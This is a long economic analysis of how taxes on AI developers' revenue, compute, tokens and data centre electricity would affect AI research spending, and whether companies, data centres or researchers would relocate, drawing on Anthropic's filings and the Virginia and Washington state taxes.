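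The table shows how much the company would cut its research. Each of the last three columns uses a different elasticity, which is the percentage by which research falls when its cost rises, or its reward falls, by 1%. Where customers pay, the table assumes they buy 1% less for every 1% increase in price.

| Tax | Rate | Who bears it | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
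| Revenue | 3% | Company | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Revenue | 3% | Customers | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Research compute | 6.7% | Company | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tokens sold to consumers | 11% | Company | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Tokens sold to consumers | 11% | Customers | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |
| Profit, with expensing | 21% | Nobody while losses last | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An elasticity of 0.5 is close to the American estimate for company inventors, 1 is close to the British estimate for research tax relief, and 2 is close to the estimate for small German firms.

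Passing the tax on to customers protects research only partly, because they buy less when prices rise. In the 3% revenue case, sales volume falls by about 3%, and so does the money available to reward research. If customers bought 2% less for each 1% price increase, passing on the whole tax would cut that money by about 6%, and the company would do better to keep its prices down and pay the tax itself.

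The table has no row in which customers bear the levy on research compute, because that levy gives the company little reason to raise prices. It doesn't raise the cost of answering another request, and the company could have made any profitable price increase before the levy. A compute tax that also covered inference would give the company more reason to raise prices, because it would raise the cost of every answer.

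At an elasticity of 2, the company cuts its research by $6 billion in response to a $3 billion tax. It would cut that much only if the tax made many of its projects unprofitable. A company that merely lacked the cash to pay the tax would cut its research by at most $3 billion, or 5%.

How much a 5% cut matters depends on how quickly research is growing. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure almost quadrupled in a year. If a company's research grew that fast, a tax that always kept it 5% smaller than it would otherwise be would delay the company by about two weeks. If research grew by only 20% a year, the delay would be more than three months.

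### Can researchers replace compute?

A company might avoid part of a compute levy by hiring more people to design better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily AI companies can do this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips. Both questions depend on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

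They compiled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and estimated

ln(K / L) = σ ln(w / r) + constant,

where K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate was 2.58, which means that companies swap researchers and compute easily.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. The relevant input is therefore research compute divided by the compute used to train a frontier model. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on this model extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

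The two results differ because a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. In the first model, the share grew because companies switched to compute as it became cheaper, and in the second, because they had to keep paying for experiments that were becoming more expensive.

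Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio of one to three to every company and year. They warn that this could make the second estimate in particular badly wrong. They also had to guess some wages and which chips each company used. The earlier paper *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1, which lies between the two estimates.

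The disagreement hardly matters for a small levy. The table shows how much a levy on compute would raise the cost of a given amount of research at the hypothetical company, which spends three quarters of its research budget on compute.

| Levy on research compute | No substitution (0) | Some substitution (1) | Easy substitution (2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 100% | 75% | 68% | 55% |

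If the company could easily substitute researchers for compute, it would respond to the 6.7% levy by using about 4% less compute and 13% more researchers to produce the same amount of research. The government would then collect slightly less. The switch would save the company little money because it had already chosen the cheapest mix before the levy. If every developer tried to hire 13% more researchers at once, wages would rise and the saving would shrink.

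Substitution matters much more for a levy that doubles the price of compute. If researchers can replace chips with other inputs, such a levy would slow AI less, though still by a large amount.

The data also end before AI systems did much of the research themselves. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. In their model of the future, research labour includes copies of an AI researcher, and each copy needs compute to run. A company could then replace taxed training experiments with more AI labour. But if the levy also covered the compute used to run those copies, it would tax both inputs, and human researchers would be the only untaxed substitute.

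### When suppliers bear the tax

The calculation so far assumes that a compute levy raises the price developers pay by its full amount. If chips or electricity are scarce, suppliers may have to accept lower prices instead.

The table applies the standard incidence formula for a competitive market to the 6.7% levy, assuming that buyers cut their use of compute by 1% for each 1% increase in price.

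| Extra supply when the price rises 1% | Share that developers bear | Increase in research cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 75% | 3.8% |

If the supply of chips is fixed, the levy changes who profits from them but not how many run. A revenue tax on all developers would have a similar effect, because it lowers what they are willing to pay for chips.

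Anthropic's accounts suggest that compute was scarce in 2026. Rijo quotes the company as saying that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. Part of the difference may be the normal price of flexibility, since a supplier that rents out chips for a few months has to find another customer afterwards. But a company that spends $5.0 billion on short-term compute in one quarter evidently can't get enough under multi-year contracts in time.

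A chip shortage protects research from a tax only if the tax covers most uses of the chips. A levy on research compute alone would fall mostly on research, even if the total supply of chips is fixed, because chips could move to untaxed uses. A cloud provider has no reason to give researchers a discount if another customer will pay the old price to run a finished model, and the developer itself could move its chips from experiments to serving customers. A levy on both training and inference leaves fewer untaxed buyers, although chips could still go to other industries or countries.

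Existing contracts delay any change in suppliers' prices. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of compute contracts, 70% of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Unless those contracts make suppliers share new taxes, Anthropic would pay the agreed price plus the levy. Because it has already committed to paying for the compute, it would not use less of it. For the first few years, the levy would therefore mainly reduce the company's cash, and it would have to make up the money by cutting costs it can still change, such as short-term compute and hiring.

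These cuts could be concentrated in a small part of the research budget. If the hypothetical company had committed to 70% of its research compute, it could change only $28.5 billion of its research spending, and cutting $3 billion from that would be a reduction of more than 10%. It could reduce that cut by moving committed chips from research to customers, if it had enough customers.

Over a longer period, the effect on suppliers depends on why their margins are high. If chip makers earn much more than they need to justify building factories, a lower price reduces their profit but not the number of factories. If they need high prices to justify building, a tax that lowers prices reduces the supply of chips a few years later. Nvidia's large market share also makes the competitive formula less reliable. In a simple textbook case, with a constant cost per chip and demand that falls in a straight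 line as the price rises, a monopolist bears half of a tax however scarce chips are.

### Funding and competition

Anthropic could easily pay a 3% revenue tax from its reserves. Nolan reported that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September 2026, including a credit line. At the third quarter's revenue pace, the tax would cost $2.0 billion a year, or 1.4% of those funds. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

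Investors would still account for the tax when valuing the shares. Suppose they expect Anthropic to reach $300 billion of revenue and $60 billion of profit. The tax would then take $9 billion, or 15% of the profit. If the company's value also fell by 15%, from $2 trillion to $1.7 trillion, it would have to sell 3.5% of itself instead of 3% to raise $60 billion. Raising money would cost a little more, but that is unlikely to stop many projects.

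The reserves look smaller beside what Anthropic has promised to spend. Rijo puts its commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Williams (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to pay for them. If revenue stopped growing and investors became reluctant to supply more money, a tax of a few billion dollars a year would come out of spending that the company could still cut. A tax that might do little harm in a boom could therefore do considerably more in a slump.

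Competition gives developers another reason to keep up their research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in automating AI research. A company that believes this will cut almost anything else before research. If its rivals all pay the same tax, each would like to spend less on research, but none wants to be the first to fall behind.

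Competition also makes it harder to pass the tax on to customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments remain. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it, according to Nolan. These companies have large profits from other businesses, so they could keep their AI prices down for longer than Anthropic could. Customers would accept a price increase more readily if every developer raised prices at once, but some would switch to open-weight models that they run themselves.

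Anthropic has already absorbed a loss slightly larger than a 3% tax would have cost it in the third quarter. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as Nolan reported. Meanwhile, its operating costs rose by 65%. The comparison understates the harm a tax would do, because lower prices, unlike a tax, attract customers, and newer models may also have been cheaper to run. Still, the comparison shows that a 3% change in the price a developer receives is small compared with the changes it already copes with.

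For a large developer that can raise money easily, an elasticity of 0.5 therefore seems more plausible than 2. At 0.5, a 3% revenue tax would reduce research by 1.5% if customers bore it and 2.5% if the company did. The elasticity could be closer to 1 for a smaller developer, or for a large one that investors had begun to doubt, and at 1 both figures would double.

### Is the innovation risk of a token tax low?

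Irwin and colleagues rate seven kinds of tax for their risk to innovation, and only the token tax gets a "low" rating. This rating follows Korinek and Lockwood's argument for taxing final consumption instead of inputs. Irwin and colleagues leave to future research how much of a token tax customers would bear and how much welfare would be lost as a result.

For the hypothetical company, a token tax cuts research less than a levy on research compute only if customers bear the token tax. At an elasticity of 1, research then falls by 3% under the token tax, compared with 5% under the levy. If the company absorbs the token tax, the two taxes cut research equally for the same revenue. Exempting business customers doesn't change this, because the government would need a higher rate on consumers to collect as much. The exemption might also make the tax harder to pass on, since many consumers can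 switch to a free plan.

The exemption does protect research at companies that use AI, such as drug developers. This is the best reason to rate the tax as low risk, but it does not apply to the American proposals, which also cover most sales to businesses.

Irwin and colleagues concede that evidence from other taxes poses "considerable challenges" for any proposal that makes inference more expensive. They would limit the damage by taxing only companies above a revenue threshold and phasing the tax in once AI profits reach transformative levels. Under these conditions, the low rating is easy to believe, partly because the tax would raise little or no money for now.

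Their high rating for taxes on computing operations is harder to assess. In their example, a developer improves its software so that it needs half as many operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens. The developer would then owe half as much under a tax on operations, but the same amount under a token tax. They count this against the tax on operations because it would no longer keep pace with the value of the work that AI replaces. But this helps innovation because the developer gets a larger reward for finding more efficient methods. Such a tax would reduce total research but direct more of what remained towards using less compute.

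The high rating for corporation tax is more accurate for profitable companies than for loss-making developers. The main risk for loss-making developers is that the government later taxes their successes without giving full relief for their failures.

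## Would AI companies and data centres move elsewhere?

The estimates so far assume that a taxed developer stays where it is and does less research. It could instead keep doing the research and move profits or operations out of the tax's reach. Companies can shift profits on paper and choose where to build their next data centre. Moving a headquarters is harder, and a working training site can hardly be moved at all. Most of the evidence concerns moves between American states, which are much easier than moves abroad.

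### Profits and patents

A developer can shift profit abroad without moving any researchers. Suppose an American company sells the rights to an unfinished model to its Irish subsidiary, then pays the subsidiary $4 billion a year to use it. This moves $4 billion of annual profit from the United States to Ireland. If the tax rate is 15% in Ireland and 21% in the United States, the company saves $240 million a year, before any American tax on foreign profits. The subsidiary is supposed to pay what an unrelated buyer would have paid for the rights, but it is hard to know what an unfinished model is worth.

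Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* cites an estimate that companies shift around 40% of global corporate profits, which costs governments $100 billion to $240 billion a year. Economists usually apply the 40% to a smaller total, the profits multinationals make outside their home countries. Not every technology company shifts its profits abroad. Google pays more than 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States, where it earns less than half of its revenue.

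Profit shifting costs the government money but does little harm to research, and may even protect it, because the company pays less tax. It can also make statistics misleading, since patents that leave an American company's books may only have gone to its subsidiary. Companies cannot use it to avoid a tax on electricity or on sales to American customers.

### Headquarters

A company's legal home can be different from the place where its managers work, and moving it from one US state to another is cheap. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that Tesla and SpaceX moved theirs from Delaware to Texas, and that Dropbox was moving its own to Nevada. Tax was not the main reason for Tesla's move, which followed a Delaware court's decision to strike down its chief executive's pay.

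Leaving the country is much harder. Since 2004, federal law has treated a new foreign parent company as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. A developer therefore can't escape federal tax by swapping its shares for those of a new company in Singapore. It could sell itself to a large foreign company, but few could afford to buy it, and the government can block foreign takeovers on security grounds. Managers, investors and access to American stock markets also tie companies to the country.

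Inference Magazine expects AI to loosen these ties. If AI agents do more of a company's work, more of its labour can move between data centres, and the company can choose its location based on electricity prices, regulation and the supply of compute. The location of its headquarters would then matter less and that of its data centres more.

### New data centres

A company planning a new site compares the profit it would keep after tax in each place. Suppose a site would make a pre-tax profit of $100 million a year in a country that taxes profit at 21%, and $95 million in one that taxes it at 10%. The company would keep $79 million in the first country and $85.5 million in the second, so it would choose the second. If the site would make only $85 million in the second country, perhaps because electricity is unreliable there, the company would keep $76.5 million and choose the first.

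In *Taxes and the Location of Production*, Devereux and Griffith (1998) used data on American multinationals in Europe to study how taxes affect where companies produce. Taxes affected which European country a company chose, but had no clear effect on whether it produced in Europe at all. Taxes seem to matter most when a company is choosing between similar places. More places can compete for an AI training site, because it can be far from its users, while the companies in the study often wanted to be near European customers.

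Research moves between American states in much the same way. In *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009), Wilson examined state research tax credits from 1981 to 2004. In the long run, a 1% fall in the cost of research in one state increased research there by about 2.5%. A 1% fall in competing states reduced that state's research by about the same amount, so if every state cut the cost together, the national total would barely change. By the same logic, much of the research that a state lost by taxing AI would reappear in other states. National tax breaks can still increase research, as the British and Canadian studies found.

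Northern Virginia has 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity. According to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, the region's attractions include a strong fibre network, cheap and reliable electricity, and large customers nearby. These advantages matter less for AI training. The report suggests that rural districts, which usually struggle to attract data centres, might be able to compete for training if they have enough power and flat land.

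### Training sites already running

An owner can move a data centre's chips, but not its building, substation or power lines. Suppose a one-gigawatt site contains $30 billion of equipment that lasts five years, losing $6 billion of its value each year. If moving leaves the equipment idle for three months, the owner loses $1.5 billion. A tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost the same site $96 million a year, so the owner would need to avoid the tax for more than 15 years to recover that loss, even before paying for a new building.

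The equipment wears out, however. The data centre trade group says owners typically replace it every three to five years, and at that point they can put the new chips somewhere else. They still have a reason to stay if the building and grid connection are good.

Washington State's legislature used this difference in 2026 when it ended a sales tax break for refurbishing existing data centres but kept the break for new ones (GeekWire, 2026). The state expects to raise $143.9 million from the change between 2027 and 2029. Taxing sites that can't move raises money with little immediate relocation, but companies deciding where to build can see how the state treated earlier investors. JLARC found that data centre companies typically consider costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a location, so a tax break is worth less to them if they expect to lose it once the site is running.

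### What Virginia's tax break attracted

Virginia has exempted large data centres from sales tax on servers, cooling systems and other equipment since 2010. The exemption saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) concluded that the exemption had a "sizable influence" on where companies built and expanded. Data Center Knowledge quotes a finding from the same year that 90% of the investment by companies with the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it.

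The 90% figure implies that companies would have abandoned nine tenths of their investment to avoid Northern Virginia's sales tax, which would have added about 6% to the cost of their equipment. That is a far stronger response than Wilson estimates for research. It is possible only if other states offer sites that are nearly as good and exempt data centres from sales tax too. According to JLARC, 28 states had some form of exemption for data centres by 2019, and another five had no sales tax.

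The evidence for the figure is weaker than it may appear. Investment grew each time Virginia widened the exemption, but cloud computing was growing too, and JLARC described the pattern as "only suggestive of cause and effect". All the company representatives it spoke to said that the exemption decided their choice between sites with similar costs, but their companies would lose money if the state ended it, so they had an incentive to say so.

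Even if the 90% figure is right, it describes competition between Virginia and other states. Virginia widened its exemption partly to compete with North Carolina, where Google and Apple had just chosen to build. A tax that applied in every American state would give companies no reason to choose one state over another.

### Virginia's new electricity tax

In June 2026 Virginia adopted a tax specifically on data centres' electricity use, which *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes as the first such statewide tax in the country. The budget law, *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028. The tax also covers electricity that companies generate themselves, so a developer can't avoid it by installing its own gas turbines.

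The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest in proportion to what each operator paid. It reaches that limit when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 6.2 gigawatts around the clock. If they used 80 billion, they would pay $880 million and get back about $280 million, minus administrative costs. The refund would reduce the effective rate to about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour.

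If power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the full tax would add 16% to the electricity bill of the one-gigawatt site above, but only about 1.5% to its combined yearly cost of electricity and equipment. The sales tax exemption on $30 billion of equipment would save the site about $1.8 billion, nine times what it would pay in electricity tax over two years. Virginia therefore remains much cheaper than a state with ordinary sales tax and no electricity tax.

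Khalil (2026) reported in *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* that a split among lawmakers over whether to end the exemption early had held up the state budget. The industry had long defended its tax breaks by threatening to leave. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, Democrats in the state Senate thought this threat had weakened because other states were considering restrictions or even moratoriums on data centres.

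It is too early to see whether they were right. The state collected the first payments in September 2026, and a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, so most of the sites now under construction were planned before the tax. A two-year tax should also have little effect on a 20-year investment unless companies expect the state to renew it. They may well expect a renewal, since Kutner (2026), *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme*, reports that supporters called the law "a good first step" on the day it passed.

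### Washington State's surcharge on technology companies

Washington's advanced computing surcharge applies to groups with more than $25 billion in worldwide revenue if at least one member develops software or hardware, sells cloud computing, or runs a large online platform. It taxes gross income from services, on top of the state's ordinary 1.5% business tax. In January 2026 the rate rose from 1.22% to 7.5%, and the annual cap for each group rose from $9 million to $75 million, according to the Washington Department of Revenue's *Select advanced computing businesses*.

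The rate looks severe, but the limit changes its effect on large companies:

| Taxable income in Washington | Surcharge before 2026 | Surcharge now | Surcharge now on another $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $6.1 million | $37.5 million | $7.5 million |
| $1 billion | $9 million | $75 million | None |
| $10 billion | $9 million | $75 million | None |

A company that already owes the maximum surcharge of $75 million pays no more when it expands in Washington, and it saves nothing by moving part of its business away unless its taxable income there falls below $1 billion. For Microsoft, the maximum is less than 0.1% of its annual American profit. Companies that owe less than the maximum have a stronger reason to move, because they save 7.5 cents for every dollar of taxable income they take elsewhere.

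Moving offices may not reduce the surcharge, because Washington generally assigns income from services to the place where the customer receives the benefit. A company that moved its engineers to Idaho would still owe the surcharge on services it sold to customers in Seattle.

*Who pays the advanced computing surcharge?* (Makings, 2026) used state data to find that only 50 groups paid the surcharge in 2025, down from 80 in 2020. This decline came before the surcharge increase, and the state exempted some health clinics during those years, so the drop is not evidence that companies left. The payers included a supermarket and seven television broadcasters, because the surcharge applies to a whole group if one member develops software. Anthropic could start paying in 2027, because its revenue passed $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

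Microsoft's position has changed as the tax has grown. Its president, Brad Smith, once proposed a higher business tax for technology companies, with the largest paying the most, according to an opinion piece in The Urbanist (2025). After the 2025 increases, Smith accused lawmakers of a "constant quest" for new taxes, as GeekWire reported. He also warned that every company would reconsider where it puts jobs if the tax burden became "prohibitive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington Hikes Taxes Could Risk Jobs* (2025).

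Smith's best example is a different tax, Seattle's payroll tax on large employers. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quotes him saying that Amazon has 10,000 fewer jobs in Seattle than when the tax began, and 25,000 more in Bellevue. The tax may have moved jobs those few miles, but the numbers alone don't show that it did, since Amazon had other reasons to grow in Bellevue.

The state's revenue figures, once published, will be a better test of the surcharge. The surcharge raised $84 million in fiscal 2025, and officials predicted that the increase would bring in another $394 million in fiscal 2027. If the increase brings in much less, companies have probably reduced or reclassified their taxable income, but that would not show whether any research had left the state.

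### Would AI development shift abroad?

Opponents of AI taxes often say that development would continue in other countries. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) predicts that development "would just shift offshore". Michel gives no evidence for this prediction and makes it after discussing tax rates near 100%, so it is of little use in judging the effects of a 3% tax.

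ITIF points to Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as growing destinations for data centres, but attributes the search for foreign sites to political resistance in the United States rather than taxes. If companies are looking abroad because they can't get permits or electricity at home, a tax would give them another reason to leave, but not the main one. A tax could even reduce the resistance if local people received some of the money.

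Tax Foundation researchers warned, as Leddy reported, that the Wyden and Warner proposals may push investment overseas because they leave out data centres abroad. This is a weakness of Wyden's tax on American data centres, because a developer could avoid it by training its next model in Canada. It is a weaker objection to Warner's bill. Equipment used mainly abroad already does not qualify for bonus depreciation, so the bill would remove an advantage that American sites have under federal tax law without creating one for foreign sites.

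How much training a tax on data centres would move abroad depends on how large the tax is compared with other cost differences. In the earlier example, Wyden's tax came to 3.3% of a data centre's yearly costs. A company might move abroad to avoid that if both sites would be ready at the same time, but probably not if the foreign site would open a year later or have less reliable power, especially while compute is scarce. The slower tax deduction for research abroad is another reason to stay.

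### Could the government stop a company from leaving?

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the president could easily stop a developer from leaving. To escape the government's control, a developer would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, and stop depending on American cloud providers.

The president controls chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which treat taking a controlled chip out of the country as an export even if the company still owns it. After declaring an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. A secret move is unrealistic because smugglers usually carry a few thousand chips at a time, and a frontier developer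 would need to move millions.

A developer could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would struggle to replace them. Washington could threaten to cut off chip makers' access to American equipment and software if they supplied the developer. Almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would have to refuse the developer as a customer. Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly use the threat of leaving to fight regulation.

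The argument is convincing for a developer that tries to leave altogether. But a tax on compute only gives a developer a reason to build its next data centre elsewhere, while keeping its headquarters, bank accounts and the government's goodwill. Redwood Research expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but its evidence for this is weaker. The government has withdrawn the Biden administration's rule requiring companies to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, and the current administration has been more lenient about exporting chips.

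The emergency powers also have legal limits. The act does not let the president block exports of information and informational materials, and courts relied on this exception in 2020 to stop restrictions on TikTok. A developer might argue that the exception covers published research or even model weights. Courts have also ruled against the tariffs President Trump imposed under the act. Redwood Research replies that tariffs are taxes, whereas the act was written for restrictions such as blocking a company's transactions.

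Export controls also cannot stop new developers from starting abroad or existing foreign developers from gaining customers. If a developer would have moved a project to London to avoid a tax, blocking the move may lead it to cancel the project. The research would then be lost even though the company stayed in the United States, so barriers to exit protect the tax base better than they protect innovation.

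### Taxing where the customer is

A destination-based tax depends on where the customer is, so moving the company or its servers does not change the bill. Suppose a developer in California sells $1 billion of AI services to Americans and $1 billion to foreigners. A 3% tax on sales to Americans costs it $30 million. If it moves everything to Toronto, it still owes $30 million, and so does a Canadian rival with the same American sales. A 3% tax on everything the company produces in the United States would cost it $60 million, all of which it could avoid by moving.

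The table compares the ways of escaping an American tax.

| American tax on | Shifting profit on paper | Moving the headquarters abroad | Building the next site abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Avoids some of it | Rarely helps | Avoids some of it |
| Compute or electricity used in the country | No effect | No effect | Avoids it for that site |
| AI services sold to American customers | No effect | No effect | No effect |

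Countries with a value-added tax collect it from foreign companies that sell digital services to their residents. A profit tax can work in a similar way if it leaves out exports and allows no deduction for imports. The $4 billion that the American company paid its Irish subsidiary would no longer reduce the American company's tax. Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed such a tax in 2016 but dropped it after retailers and other importers objected.

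A destination-based tax removes only the developer's reason to move. The research losses estimated for the hypothetical company would remain.

Such a tax can give customers a reason to move. If the tax covers business use, a software company in Texas pays 3% more for its AI than a rival in Canada, and both can sell software to Americans. A company with offices in both countries might buy its AI through the Canadian office. Exempting businesses, as a value-added tax in effect does, solves this problem, but the government then has to distinguish consumers from businesses.

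### When countries act alone

European countries have tried taxing technology companies where their users are. In 2019 France introduced a digital services tax of 3% on large companies' revenue from online advertising and marketplaces. Such taxes give companies little reason to leave, and several raised their prices instead. Google, for example, added a 2% fee to advertisements shown in Britain after Britain introduced its own tax.

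The United States responded with trade threats because most of the companies taxed were American. It announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, which would have raised $325 million a year if trade had not changed, but suspended the tariff before it took effect. France and Britain kept their taxes, but Canada gave up its 3% tax in June 2025, the night before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks.

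If one country alone taxes the compute within its borders, data centres can go elsewhere. If it taxes sales to its residents instead, developers can't avoid the tax by moving, but a tax that only a few American companies pay is likely to bring the same threats. Extending an existing value-added tax to more digital services is safer, because local companies pay it too.

The United States has less to fear from retaliation if it taxes its own companies, and developers would be reluctant to give up its large market. Its main danger in acting alone is that a tax on compute would push future training sites abroad. A tax on sales to Americans would avoid that.

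### When countries act together

If countries charge the same tax, companies can't lower their tax by moving between them. More than 140 countries agreed to try this for corporate profits through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of the plan's two parts, as described by Windfall Trust, sets a minimum tax of 15% for groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If a subsidiary pays 9% in one country, another country where the group operates can collect the missing 6%. Companies then have less reason to shift profits to the low-tax country, because they pay 15% either way.

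The other part would let countries tax some of the profit that companies make from their residents. Profit of up to 10% of revenue would still be taxed under the old rules, but the countries where a company's customers are could tax a quarter of anything above that. If a developer made $30 billion of profit on $100 billion of revenue, $20 billion would be above the threshold, and its customers' countries could tax $5 billion of that. If French customers supplied a tenth of the revenue, France could tax $500 million.

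American objections have stalled the plan to share out profits, and the minimum tax is going ahead without American multinationals. Countries can still charge their own 15% minimum on profits that American companies report within their borders, and the United States has a separate, lower minimum on its companies' foreign profits. But most of the leading AI developers outside China are American, so the agreement leaves them out and a low-tax country can still attract some of their profits.

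Windfall Trust eventually wants to raise the minimum for the most profitable companies above the rates most countries charge today. It estimates that a 25% minimum would bring in at least $400 billion a year, but accepts that this is a long-term plan and that the United States is unlikely to join soon. Even if every country joined, the minimum would raise little from a developer that makes no profit, and it would not stop developers from moving training to avoid a tax on compute. Preventing that would take an agreement among the countries with enough electricity and chips to host large training sites, a much smaller group than the 140.

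## Would AI researchers move, or be paid less?

Higher income taxes give researchers a reason to live elsewhere, while taxes on AI companies can reduce what those companies will pay them. Studies of inventors suggest that few Americans would emigrate but foreign researchers are much more mobile. If researchers accepted lower pay instead of leaving, a tax would cut research by less than it cut research spending.

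### Taxes on the company and taxes on its staff

Suppose a researcher in San Francisco receives $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in shares, and pays half of the total in tax. One more percentage point of state income tax would cost the researcher $10,000. Moving to Texas would avoid this, even if the researcher kept the same job.

A 3% tax on the company's revenue can cost the researcher money by lowering the value of their shares. In the earlier example of Anthropic's share sale, such a tax lowered the company's value by 15%. The researcher's shares would then be worth $105,000 less, or about $52,500 less after income tax. Raising the researcher's income tax rate by five percentage points would cost them about as much. The researcher could not avoid the loss by moving to Texas, because the shares are worth the same everywhere, but might avoid it by joining an employer that the tax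 does not cover.

The fall in the share price mainly hurts people whose companies have already promised them a fixed number of shares. Companies usually set new awards in dollars, so a new recruit would get more shares. But if every developer owed the tax, they might all offer new recruits less.

### Moves between countries

The best evidence on emigration comes from *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2015), which used patents to follow inventors in eight rich countries from 1977 to 2000. It focused on company employees whose patents put them in the top 1% by citations, and compared them with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. The less successful inventors faced the same economy but were less likely to earn enough to pay the top rate of income tax.

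When the share of income left after tax at the top rate rose by 1%, the number of top inventors living in their own country rose by 0.03% and the number of top foreign inventors rose by about 1%. If the average country cut its top rate from 60% to 50%, it would keep 1% more of its own top inventors and attract 26% more foreign ones.

Both elasticities come from the same formula:

elasticity = a × (1 − P),

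where a measures how much taxes matter to inventors and P is the chance that a particular inventor lives in the country. The study's estimates put a at about 1.24. For a foreigner with a 20% chance of choosing the United States, the elasticity is about 1. For an American with a 99.75% chance of staying, it is 0.003, which matches the study's estimate for Americans. Americans may therefore care about taxes as much as foreigners do, but most have such strong reasons to stay that taxes rarely change their decision. The formula builds in some of this gap, but simple comparisons of countries over time also found that foreign inventors responded more.

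Suppose a developer employs 600 American and 400 foreign researchers of this quality, and higher income taxes reduce the share of pay they keep by 10%. Based on the study's figures for the United States, the developer would lose, or fail to attract, about 39 of the foreign researchers and none of the Americans.

A similar pattern followed a 1986 law that cut the top US federal income tax rate from 50% to 28%. The number of top foreign inventors in the country grew by 6.8% a year before the cut and 16.4% a year after it. Growth slowed slightly among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, most of whom gained little from the cut.

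Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors were much less sensitive to a country's income tax if their employer did a large share of its research there. Corporate tax rates did not help explain where inventors lived. A tax on an AI developer's profits would therefore probably not lead its staff to emigrate while its main laboratories stayed in the United States. But the study's data end in 2000, long before video calls and cloud computing made it easier to do research from another country.

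Some countries offer low taxes to attract foreign staff. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020) lists eight European schemes, including a flat 27% income tax in Denmark for up to seven years and 24% in Spain for six. These offers are more attractive to the foreign researchers on whom American developers depend than to American citizens, who still owe American tax wherever they live, minus a credit for foreign tax.

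### Moves between American states

Moving to another state requires no visa or new language, and a researcher may be able to transfer to another office of the same company. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) found that the top 5% of American inventors by number of patents responded strongly to state taxes. The study counted how many of them moved between each pair of states every year from 1977 to 2010, and compared changes in that number with changes in the tax gap between the two states.

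When after-tax income rose by 1% in one state relative to another, the net flow of star scientists to that state rose by 1.8% in the long run. Only a small part of the population moves in any year, so the number of star scientists living in the state would grow by only an extra 0.4% a year until relative taxes changed again. Moretti and Wilson estimate that New York attracted about three more star scientists a year by cutting its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006.

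State taxes on companies had an equally large effect (an elasticity of 1.9), but only on scientists in private companies. They had no effect in states that tax a company based on its sales there, where employing more people doesn't raise its tax bill. This is direct evidence that taxing companies based on where their customers are gives them little reason to move researchers.

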